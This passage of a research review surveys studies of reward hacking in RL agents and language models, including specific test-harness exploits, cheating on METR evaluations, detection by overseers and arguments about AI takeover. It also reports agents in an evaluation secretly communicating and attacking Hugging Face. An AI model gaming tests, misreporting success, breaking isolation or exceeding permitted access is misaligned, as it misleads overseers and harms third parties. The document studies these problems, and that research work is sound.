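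Metoyer then gave new agents a free action that set every need to zero, which gave the full reward of 0.64 if they used it at the first step. The success rate averaged over all of training fell from 0.829 without the action to 0.136 with it, and only 4 of 20 agents solved the task, compared with all 20 without it. In a separate comparison, agents with no internal reward averaged 0.286. Metoyer had published his prediction of a collapse, and the rule he used to make it, before running the test.

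The reset action did damage even though agents with it earned only slightly more internal reward than agents without it, an average of 0.637 per episode compared with 0.592. They also didn't overuse it. Late in training they chose it on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among the seven actions. The damage more likely came from how the reward works. Three of the four needs never grow back, so a single reset uses up the reward that would have led the agent to pick up the key and open the door. The agents' behaviour also stayed close to random, which is consistent with their having little reward left to guide them.

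This is good evidence that limited reach can prevent an exploit completely, since the agents without the action learned well. It is also evidence that the protection is easily removed. An agent acting at random would press the new button after about seven steps on average, so it needed no knowledge or long search to find it. The earlier runs could not have revealed the exploit, because the action was absent from all of them. A long record without exploits can show that they are rare, but only while the agent's options stay the same. Metoyer tested one reward on one task with a reset that carried no penalty, and a penalized or well-hidden reset might do less harm.

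### How often more pressure does harm

Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to be flawed, so five falls out of nine doesn't show how common such falls are. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a broader estimate from about 3,000 small, randomly generated environments, such as grids with up to 196 squares. The researchers drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make ten proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it. As they increased the optimisation pressure step by step, true reward rose at first and later fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

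That figure depends on how the researchers drew the proxies, and it includes even very small falls. The agents also computed their policies from a complete and accurate description of the environment, so ignorance could not restrain them.

In further tests, the researchers varied one feature of the environment at a time. Agents that gave less weight to the future tended to have slightly smaller falls. So did agents with more actions to choose from, which is the opposite of what a simple argument from reach would suggest. The number of situations had no significant effect. All of these effects are tiny. The correlation with the number of actions was −0.06, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation, while the correlation with the proxy's distance from the true reward was 0.29, which accounts for about 8%. But random actions in a random environment are a poor model of reach,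 because counting actions doesn't capture what each one does, and that was why Metoyer's reset mattered.

Short-sightedness does more to prevent an exploit when the exploit takes several steps to set up. *MONA* (2025) studies an agent that pushes boxes into a hole on a grid in view of a camera, and can cheat by first blocking the camera with boxes. The experimenters varied the number of boxes needed to block it from one to three. The more boxes the exploit took, the further ahead training could optimise without producing it. A short horizon can make an agent ignore delayed harm, but here it also kept the agent from setting up an exploit whose reward came later. Enlarging the grid made both honest work and cheating harder to learn, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

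### Policy size at equal pressure

Experiments on language models can separate a different pair of factors, how capable a model is at the start and how strongly it is then optimised. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained small reward models to imitate the preferences of a large "gold" reward model, which they treated as the true objective. They then optimised language models against the small reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the highest-scoring of *n* answers.

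They measured pressure by the divergence between the optimised model and its starting point, the same quantity that the agent pays for in Goldilocks' Law. With *d* for the square root of the divergence, the gold score under best-of-*n* selection follows

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

It peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting level at twice that value. Both constants depend on the size of the reward model, and *β*, which produces the decline, shrinks steadily as the model grows.

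The size of the language model had much less effect. Gao and colleagues compared a model with 1.2 billion parameters to one with 6 billion. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold score at nearly the same divergence. The gap between proxy score and gold score, which indicates how much a model was exploiting the proxy's errors, was also almost identical for the two models.

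The larger model didn't find the reward model's errors under less pressure, as it should have if exploitation depended mainly on what a model knows. This favours the search view. But a larger language model's extra knowledge is mostly about language and the world, and neither model had any information about where the reward model went wrong. Gao and colleagues also tested only two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the pattern may not hold for stronger ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) nevertheless cites the result to support its choice of policy.

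Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of information behind the proxy. They suppose that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*, and that people have made *M* comparisons between pairs of answers. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability *p*. If *K* is the divergence, the average gain in true reward is then at most

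*σ* × √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

The first limit comes from pressure. The second arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the data give no reason to prefer any answer outside that set. So on average, the agent can do no better than the best relevant answer in that set. The best of many draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

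With *p* at 0.01, for instance, divergence is useful up to about 4.1 with 3,000 comparisons and up to about 8.7 with 300,000. This hundredfold increase in data raises the maximum gain by only about 45%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

This formula concerns knowledge of the goal. It explains why search alone can't raise true reward above the ceiling, but it doesn't imply that true reward must fall once pressure passes the limit. It also assumes, much as the theorem of Marklund and colleagues does, that learning about one answer gives no information about any other, whereas real reward models generalise.

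### Larger models since then

In newer experiments, larger models consistently gained less from this kind of training. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), the average improvement fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the language model grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters with the reward model held fixed. The experiments gave conflicting results on whether larger models exploit their proxies more.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the closest match to the result of Gao and colleagues. A weaker model marked medical answers against a checklist during training, and a panel of three stronger models checked the marks afterwards. The panel rated answers from policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters above those from a smaller one. But it also rejected a growing share of the checklist items that each policy newly got credit for, and this share grew at a comparable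 rate at all three sizes.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead reports that larger models hacked less in tasks that combine text and images. Even so, the lowest rate in any condition was 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that visible hacking increased with model size. It was substantial only from 7 billion parameters, where the rate was 0.48, and rose to 0.65 at 14 billion.

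These findings can all be right, because a larger model is better at both honest work and cheating. If honest work is harder than the exploit, extra capability may make honest work achievable and the exploit less attractive, but it may do the opposite if the exploit is harder. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports the first part of this explanation with a direct test. Its models solved problems legitimately for a period, then returned to hacking. Giving one model easier problems prevented the return. Limiting how many correct answers counted towards each training update made the return happen sooner, and tighter limits had a larger effect.

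Small models may also exploit proxies in cruder ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies training without a separate reward model, found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. A model can write longer answers without understanding the proxy, so limited capability does little to prevent that exploit.

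### Sudden shifts

In the motorway task, every network below a certain size merged, and only larger ones stopped their cars. Tests on the smaller networks would therefore have suggested that the proxy was safe. A restraint can hold through many such tests and then fail with little warning when the agent becomes slightly stronger.

It is less certain how sudden the shifts were. The data that Pan and colleagues released for testing detectors cover between 10 and 23 trained networks per task, spread over a wide range of sizes, so a gradual change between two neighbouring sizes would look like a jump. Gao and colleagues found no jump. They fitted their formula to results for up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The difference may arise because a reward model has many small errors, which selection exploits gradually, while the motorway offers one distinct alternative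 strategy that an agent either uses or doesn't.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains geometrically how steadily increasing optimization pressure can make training turn abruptly. The visit counts of all possible policies (how often each takes each action in each situation) form a solid with flat faces. Training moves through this solid in roughly the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises true reward fastest, true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the face. The proxy still rises, but the new direction may lower true reward. The path turns again at each further face, and true reward may start to fall at any of these turns.

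It is difficult to detect from outside when an agent is exploiting its proxy. In most of the environments that Pan and colleagues checked, proxy and true reward had a clear positive correlation even in fully trained agents, so a high correlation would have been falsely reassuring. They also built detectors that compare an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted network. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect detection, the detectors scored between 45% and 89%, and each scored below 60% on at least one task. With language models, even the true reward may give only a faint sign of cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), cheating began as true reward dropped in some models, but in others true reward merely stopped rising, which could be mistaken for the normal end of learning. Researchers have started trying to forecast the onset of cheating before training, as in *SimHack*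 (2026).

The proxy rises more slowly after each turn, which gives a designer a way to decide when to stop. If the designer knows that the proxy's direction is at most an angle *θ* from the true reward's, the safe rule is to stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin *θ* times the steepest possible gain. For an angle of 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum rate. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it is cautious and gave up an average of 10% to 44% of that reward, depending on the type of environment. It also needs a reliable limit on the proxy's error, because a designer who sets *θ* too low loses the guarantee.

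## Whether language models find exploits through knowledge or through search

The agents in Riverraid and the motorway simulation started training with no knowledge of planes or roads. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. These usually include programming manuals, complaints about faulty tests and research papers on reward hacking, so pretraining can teach a model how an exploit works before it attempts any task. The model then searches by trial and error during reinforcement learning.

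In a common version of this training, called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and training compares the attempts with one another. As *SimHack* models it, the push that an attempt receives is roughly

push = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard programming problem, with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. If every attempt fails, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem, however many loopholes the tests contain. If one attempt passes by using an exploit, training reinforces that attempt with a weight of about 3.9. If eight honest attempts also pass, the weight on the exploit falls to about 0.9, because passing is less rare.

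A model has to produce an exploit at least once before training can reinforce it, and training reinforces it most where honest success is rare. Knowledge matters mainly because it affects how often the model tries the exploit before that reinforcement begins.

### Loopholes that take more work to use

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, tested whether a model is less likely to use an exploit that takes more work. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on maths problems whose prompts revealed the answer. In the easiest version, the model only had to copy a number. In the others, it had to calculate the number in one, two or three steps from an expression such as 3 × 3 + 3.

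When the prompt gave the number directly, the model came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each extra step of arithmetic delayed exploitation, but every version still ended with a reward near 1, as the search view predicts.

An honest solution would have earned the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't prove that the model was using the hint. Wang and colleagues checked this in a related experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, which failed when they replaced the hint with a wrong one. A bigger limitation is that the hint was in plain view and the arithmetic was easy, so the experiment made the exploit slower to use but barely harder to think of.

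Two other loopholes in the study are better tests of whether models need prior knowledge of an exploit, because Wang and colleagues invented them. The program that marked maths answers accepted any negative number, and the program that marked code accepted anything containing the keyword "else". Pretraining is very unlikely to have taught a model either rule, yet models learned to exploit both. In one run, this happened even though only half of the maths problems had the faulty marking.

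This is good evidence that search can find an exploit nobody has written about. But both exploits are very close to ordinary work. Some maths problems have negative answers and many programs contain an "else", so a model would earn undeserved rewards by accident from the start.

### More search on long programming tasks

An agent can also search by repeatedly revising its work, without any change to the model. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set combined the features, as real use would. For example, the visible tests for a database checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test could require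 both in one query. The written specification covered everything in the hidden tests, so a sound program would pass both sets. *SpecBench* measured reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but more revision steps didn't reliably close the gap between their visible and hidden test scores. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the gap at the 90th percentile often grew. The search strategy made no consistent difference either. Branching out from the best version so far gave one agent, Codex, its highest hidden score, but gave another, OpenCode, its largest gap. A third, Claude Code, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under all three strategies tested.

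Some of these gaps came from blatant exploits, such as one agent's 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the inputs of the visible tests. Other agents built features that worked separately but failed together, which looks more like unfinished work. A gap can also grow while the program improves. If the visible pass rate rises from 60% to 95% and the hidden one from 50% to 60%, the gap grows from 10 points to 35. These results show that more search doesn't make up for a weak set of tests, but they are weaker evidence that search discovers exploits.

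### Loopholes in laws and regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* compares several ways of searching with the same number of attempts. Of its 72 simulated environments, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed certain loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 are versions of those set in invented worlds. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B reads the rules and the scoring and writes a plan, and a second model works out the plan's score. Nobody asks the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploits one, the environment adds a rule against it, so the model has to find another.

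Reinforcement learning changes the model after each round, while the other methods leave it as it was. Plain sampling draws all the plans at once, without the added rules. Repeated prompting shows the model the growing list of rules. The evolutionary method combines and alters earlier strategies. They found these shares of the known loopholes:

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
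|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary method | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, but the same model had already proposed over half of those loopholes without learning from any reward. The loopholes are public record, so the model may well have read about them in pretraining. Reinforcement learning had no advantage on the other two sets.

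Memory of particular laws can't explain everything, though. When trained only on the real regulations, the model found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in each of the other two sets than when trained on that set itself. That figure is for the best of several saved versions of the model, so it is probably somewhat high. The model also didn't need to recognise loopholes as exploitative to find them. When the researchers asked it to judge the ones it had found, it flagged only 37%.

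The researchers tried several defences on three of the real regulations, where a model trained without defences found 70% of the known loopholes. Making the model's attempts less varied worked best, reducing the share to 57%, while making them more varied raised it to 80%. The other defences, such as penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, left the share between 63% and 73%. If each of these environments had ten known loopholes, as the scores suggest, the model found only about four fewer of the thirty under the best defence. The differences could easily be chance, but their direction fits the view that models find exploits through search, since less varied attempts cover fewer candidates.

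In a separate test on all 32 regulations, the researchers multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole but found about the same number overall.

### Documents about exploitation

Researchers can also add knowledge to a model directly and see what changes. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work that Anthropic published in January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues used a language model to write two large sets of documents. One set described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said it never does this. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. The researchers then continued pretraining several models on one set or the other.

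The researchers tested the models on tasks that invite exploitation, such as writing a highly persuasive review of a phone. In the largest model of an internal series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set and fell from 4.7% to 3.5% after the second. In a separate model, Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell from 4.1% to 2.9% after the second. One model in the series showed no rise after the first set, and the researchers don't know why.

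A model hardly needs to be taught how to exaggerate in a review, so the documents probably changed its inclinations more than its abilities. A coding test in the same study supports this. The prompt included the grading program and comments explaining a flaw in it, so every model had the relevant information. Haiku tried to exploit the flaw in only 0.02% of cases, rising to 0.09% after training on the documents that encouraged exploitation. Realistic further training returned the rate to about zero.

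Knowing about a flaw therefore doesn't often lead a model to exploit it when nothing has rewarded the model for doing so. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models in a toy environment that rewarded exploitation, and all of them exploited more.

### Knowledge followed by reinforcement learning

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model knowledge of particular exploits, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which led it to use them. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) followed this design at Meta in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* and also tested what happens without one of the two steps.

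The researchers trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard programming problems. A solution could make the test program report a false pass in three ways: by stopping the tests early and signalling success, by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or by adding a file that changes how the results are reported. They counted a solution as an exploit only if it contained one of these tricks, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check.

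In one version, the prompt described all three tricks. After 500 training steps, almost every passing solution was an exploit, and honest success stayed near zero. Some prompts also told the model not to use the tricks, which delayed exploitation and reduced it slightly. Those warnings described the tricks in detail, so they also gave the model knowledge of how to exploit.

In another version, the models learned about the tricks from about 49,000 synthetic documents, which presented them as misaligned behaviour. The reinforcement learning prompts didn't mention the tricks. Exploits still emerged in all four models, although the models settled on different ones.

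The researchers ran the controls on two of the models. With only reinforcement learning or only the documents, the models rarely got any solution past even the flawed tests. When other models saw solutions from these controls, almost none produced an exploit. This is the clearest evidence that a search can fail to find an exploit when the model doesn't know about it. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers tracked how exploits spread to other models, not how often each control produced one. The control models might also have found exploits with longer training.

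It is also uncertain whether the models lacked the knowledge. One of the four could identify the tricks in multiple-choice questions without having seen the documents, although the questions were easy, since each had only two options and the correct one usually explained how the trick worked. A model can recognise an exploit in a question but almost never write one unprompted, so the documents may have helped mainly by making the model more likely to try something it could already recognise.

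*Countdown-Code* shows that exploitation can depend heavily on a reminder. In training, the prompt described a loophole, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters exploited it nearly 100% of the time. Without the description, they almost never exploited it, although they had already done so successfully many times.

Even experiments on larger models give the model hints. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and the prompt hinted at the available exploits. The researchers may have added the hints only to save computing time, but that would also suggest that models are slow to find exploits unaided.

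### Predicting when exploitation takes over

If discovery is what limits exploitation, the rate at which a model exploits a loophole before training should predict how soon exploits become common during training. *SimHack* tests this with 325 training runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In one environment, a model could write its own lenient tests. In another, it could write a program that gave the right answers only for the examples in the prompt. *SimHack* defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts were exploits.

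The runs included 19.3 million attempts and took about 9,000 hours of processor time. At an assumed $2 an hour, the search cost about a tenth of a cent per attempt.

The starting rate of exploitation was a poor predictor of how soon a model reached onset. Some models that exploited more at first took longer, and others that rarely exploited at first got there quickly. The most common early exploit also didn't always become the dominant one. In the second environment, many early programs were honest attempts that passed the examples but were wrong, and few hard-coded answers for particular inputs. Hard-coding eventually became dominant, probably because it works on almost any problem.

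Two other findings help explain onset. The first is that onset came earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem. The researchers suggest that extra attempts raise the chance that a rare exploit turns up and training reinforces it. However, they measured onset in training steps, and a step with 64 attempts per problem uses four times as many attempts as a step with 16, so the result doesn't show that larger groups needed fewer attempts in total.

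Second, exploitation took over sooner when training started with the easy problems. The researchers think this is because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where honest solutions are rare and exploits have little competition. The push formula fits this explanation, since it gives an exploit more than four times as much push when no honest attempt in its group succeeds as when eight do.

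The researchers then built a simulator, also called SimHack, to predict onset. For each problem, it tracks the chances of an honest solution, an exploit and any other result. It draws a batch of attempts at random, updates those chances according to which attempts earned a reward, and repeats. Success on one problem can also change the chances on others, so an exploit found once can spread. The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model. They then measured the larger model's behaviour before training and used the simulator to predict onset in eight training set-ups for that model.

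| Prediction based on | Error in median onset | Correlation with the true order of the set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same set-up | 23.5% | 0.67 |

Even five real runs predicted five others poorly, which shows how much the onset of exploitation depends on chance. The simulator's average error includes one set-up where both methods had no error, probably because exploitation never took over before training ended. Without that set-up, the simulator's average error rises to about 12.9%.

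The researchers also used the simulator to choose four orders for the problems. In real training, these delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders. The model, the loophole and the set of problems stayed the same, so ignorance can't explain the delay. Discovering an exploit is one bottleneck, but the exploit also has to outcompete honest work, and the order of the problems affects how quickly it does.

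### Stronger models with the same amount of search

A stronger model usually knows more, so comparing models given the same amount of search is a rough test of what knowledge adds. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* repeated its training on four other models with the same settings. On the real regulations, a 4-billion-parameter model found 51.9% of the known loopholes and a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family found 51.6%. Two models from another family found 46.9% and 46.3%. Gao and colleagues likewise found that the size of the language model made little difference at equal optimisation pressure.

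In *SpecBench*, all the models had nearly the same visible scores, but the weaker ones had lower hidden scores and therefore larger gaps between the two. The stronger models could do more of the work honestly, though even the strongest still had a gap.

Hu and colleagues at Meta ran a comparison with almost no search at all. They took one of their trained models, which mostly used the trick of changing how results are reported, and showed its solutions to other models. The solutions were for different problems, and the prompt said that they had passed the tests. Each model then wrote one solution per problem and got no feedback. With ten solutions to look at, the models produced exploits at these rates:

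| Model | Share of solutions that were exploits |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |

Most of the weaker models seldom copied the exploit, perhaps because they couldn't adapt it to a new problem. The stronger models ranged from copying it almost never to copying it most of the time, so capability alone doesn't determine how often a model copies it. How the exploit looked also mattered. When the examples stopped the tests early instead, Claude Opus 4.7 produced exploits only 18.6% of the time. The researchers point out that a file for reporting results looks like ordinary shared infrastructure. Some models may have copied it without realising what it did, which would be closer to a mistake about the file than a deliberate exploit.

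The first model needed 500 steps of reinforcement learning to find the exploit through search, and the others then learned it from a few examples.

An exploit can also pass along a chain of models, each of which sees *k* passing solutions from the one before. Hu and colleagues show that, while exploits are still rare among those solutions, each link multiplies their share by about

*R* = *k* × *θ* / *u*

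Here *θ* is the chance that a model produces an exploit after seeing exactly one, and *u* is the chance that it passes the tests after seeing none. The formula assumes that a model never produces an exploit unless it has seen one. As before, honest success holds exploits back, this time by diluting them. With *k* at 5 and *θ* at 0.1, for instance, exploits die out if *u* is 0.8 (*R* is about 0.6) but spread if *u* is 0.25 (*R* is 2).

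The researchers estimated *R* for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems at 3.4 when the copied code included comments justifying the exploit, and below 1 when it didn't. The justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain, although no training took place after the first model.

### How much knowledge search needs

The strongest version of the search view is that an agent can find exploits with no relevant knowledge. For language models, the best support for this claim comes from the invented marking rules, where ordinary attempts were enough to find the loophole by accident. The controls at Meta are evidence against extending the claim to exploits that a model rarely produces by accident.

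The evidence better fits a weaker version, in which a model needs enough knowledge to try an exploit occasionally and can learn most of the rest through search. *SimHack*'s standard setting uses 256 attempts per training step. At that rate, an exploit that appears once in a billion attempts would take about four million steps to appear, but describing it in a prompt could make it common.

A model can use an exploit without having an accurate picture of the wider world, or even understanding that the behaviour is an exploit. Models learned exploits from documents that condemned them, and some copied exploits from a few examples. Ignorance is therefore an unreliable restraint on a language model, because pretraining covers many known exploits and a carelessly written prompt can supply another.

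Knowledge isn't enough to make exploitation common, either. Haiku hardly ever exploited the flaw, even when it had been given an explanation of it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and finds that reinforcement learning is associated with substantially higher rates of reward hacking. The two models presumably know much the same things, which suggests that training caused the difference. But the comparison can't show whether R1-Zero had discovered particular exploits or had become more inclined to look for them.

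Ignorance should protect best against exploits that are new and give no credit for partial success, like the 60 switches, but none of these experiments tests one. The invented marking rules were new, but exploiting them took a single step. The tricks for fooling the test program were harder to find by chance, but programmers had already written about them.

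## Whether the restraint lasts when agents act outside simulators

The best remaining argument that ignorance makes an agent safer is that an agent that doesn't know where an exploit is has to search for it, and outside software that search may be impractical. The models in *SimHack* made 19.3 million attempts at programming problems for about a tenth of a cent each, but nobody can try that many treatments on patients.

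### What a real trial costs

Real trials take time and money. Suppose a medical system has to wait six months to see how a treatment turned out, and one treatment in a thousand is an exploit. A blind search would need 1,000 trials on average, which would take 500 years if run one after another. Testing 100 patients at a time would shorten this to five years, and at $10,000 a patient the search would cost $10 million. If only one treatment in a million is an exploit, testing 100 patients at a time would take 5,000 years and cost $10 billion.

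People also notice what happens to patients. Let *p* be the chance that a trial turns up an exploit, and *q* the chance that a trial without one leads somebody to stop the search. The chance that the agent finds an exploit before anyone stops it is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

If *p* is one in a thousand and *q* is one in a hundred, this comes to about 9%. The agent's budget doesn't appear in the formula because people will probably stop the agent before it can use extra trials. Search is therefore a much poorer substitute for knowledge when somebody is watching. An agent that knows enough to make one candidate in ten an exploit still succeeds about 92% of the time. If concealment lowers *q* to one in ten thousand, even the ignorant agent succeeds about 91% of the time.

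Some trials also can't be undone. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, Barak and Edelman point out that a chess program can go back to an earlier position and try a different move. Nobody can do that with a patient. If every step carries some risk of a dead end, they argue, the chance of useful feedback falls exponentially with the number of steps. At a 5% risk per step, about 60% of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do. Their argument is about learning in general, but it applies to exploits too, because a long exploit is as hard to learn by trial and error as a long honest task.

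All of this depends on how long the proxy takes to measure, which may be much less time than the true objective takes. Designers often choose a proxy because it is quick, such as a scan after the operation instead of survival five years later. A system scored on killing cancer cells would learn the effect of acid the same day. The slowness of real medicine may therefore push designers towards quick proxies, which make exploits faster to test. An agent that can't run trials may instead act on its predictions, which brings the dangers of planning with a flawed model.

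Slow feedback seems to hold back current systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, added tasks that require judgement to its tests in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. The judgement tasks are still desk tasks, and they measure honest work, so the results support the argument about hospitals only indirectly.

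### Plans in an unpredictable world

An agent with a good enough world model might find a distant exploit by planning, without the trials. Barak and Edelman doubt that planning can do this over long periods. Their essay is about whether AI systems could take control from humans, which would require plans that last for years and involve very many people. They compare such plans to weather forecasts. Complex models are much more accurate than simple ones over a few days, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until even the best do no better than a rule of thumb. They expect AI to have a large advantage over humans as an engineer, but little or no advantage as a chief executive.

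If the errors in a forecast double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold after ten doublings, or 30 days. An agent that measures the present a thousand times more accurately can therefore forecast only about 30 days further ahead.

Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Heads of the largest companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if processing information were the key to long-range decisions, companies would choose leaders from the very top scorers. This is weak evidence about machines, whose abilities may lie far outside the human range. A reader commenting on the essay also questions the comparison, since scientists may pursue one goal for decades while many companies focus mostly on the next quarter.

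Another reader objects that an AI needs only one long plan that works, so Barak and Edelman have to show that no such plan exists. The reader is right about the burden of proof, but the AI would also have to recognise the plan in advance, which is difficult when outcomes are unpredictable.

An agent in an unpredictable world doesn't have to settle its whole plan at the start. If it checks its progress and changes course, it only needs to predict events as far as the next check. A sailor who can't forecast next month's wind can still cross an ocean by adjusting the sails. Unpredictability can also make honest work harder than exploitation. Whether a patient will be healthy in five years depends on many things that nobody can forecast, while acid has much the same effect on everyone. An agent that finds the future hard to predict may therefore prefer the exploit because its result is more certain.

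Barak and Edelman accept that a system trained on a short-term measure, such as a set of tests for bridge designs, may still over-optimise it. They think regularisation, which discourages extreme solutions, can probably deal with this, but Goldilocks' Law shows that the regularisation has to be about the right strength. Their main argument is therefore a reason to expect fewer exploits that need years of planning, such as filling the world with molecular smiley faces, but it doesn't apply to exploits that take only an afternoon.

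### Cheap attempts in software

Much of the world's work happens on computers, so an agent can affect real people and companies without the expense of a physical trial. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute gives an idea of the cost. It spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected to withstand every model released in 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest run cost about $50, and the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. At the median cost, 1,000 attempts would come to $168,000, a small sum for a large company.

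An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, so cheap attempts didn't make up for its lack of skill. But stronger models overcame that restraint within the same year, much as a slightly larger network suddenly changed strategy in the motorway task. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*, the newer models formed hypotheses and experimented instead of relying only on known techniques. They therefore learned some of what they needed during the attempt.

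The institute had asked for the break-in, so this was a test of ability and involved no proxy exploitation. The network had no defenders to notice an attempt and respond, so *q* in the formula above was zero. A technical error had also given the models extra access at the start.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 does involve exploitation. It uses a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, call the 50% time horizon: the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) obtained three very different horizons from the same software tasks, depending on how it treated attempts that involved cheating:

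| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and the largest is far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably.

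A raw score that counts cheating as success is a proxy for ability, and it gave a horizon more than 20 times as long as the score that counts cheating as failure. When METR excluded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks, because every recorded attempt on them involved cheating. This fits the earlier finding that exploits become the main strategy where honest success is rare. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the measured rate depends partly on the test.

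Agents can now work for longer, which gives them more chances to try something, get it wrong and try again. According to figures from METR's November update, cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can complete tasks of about a working week, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than such tests. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which agents manage much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply. If he is right, some of the restraint survives even in software, at least for now.

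### Copies that pool their attempts

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

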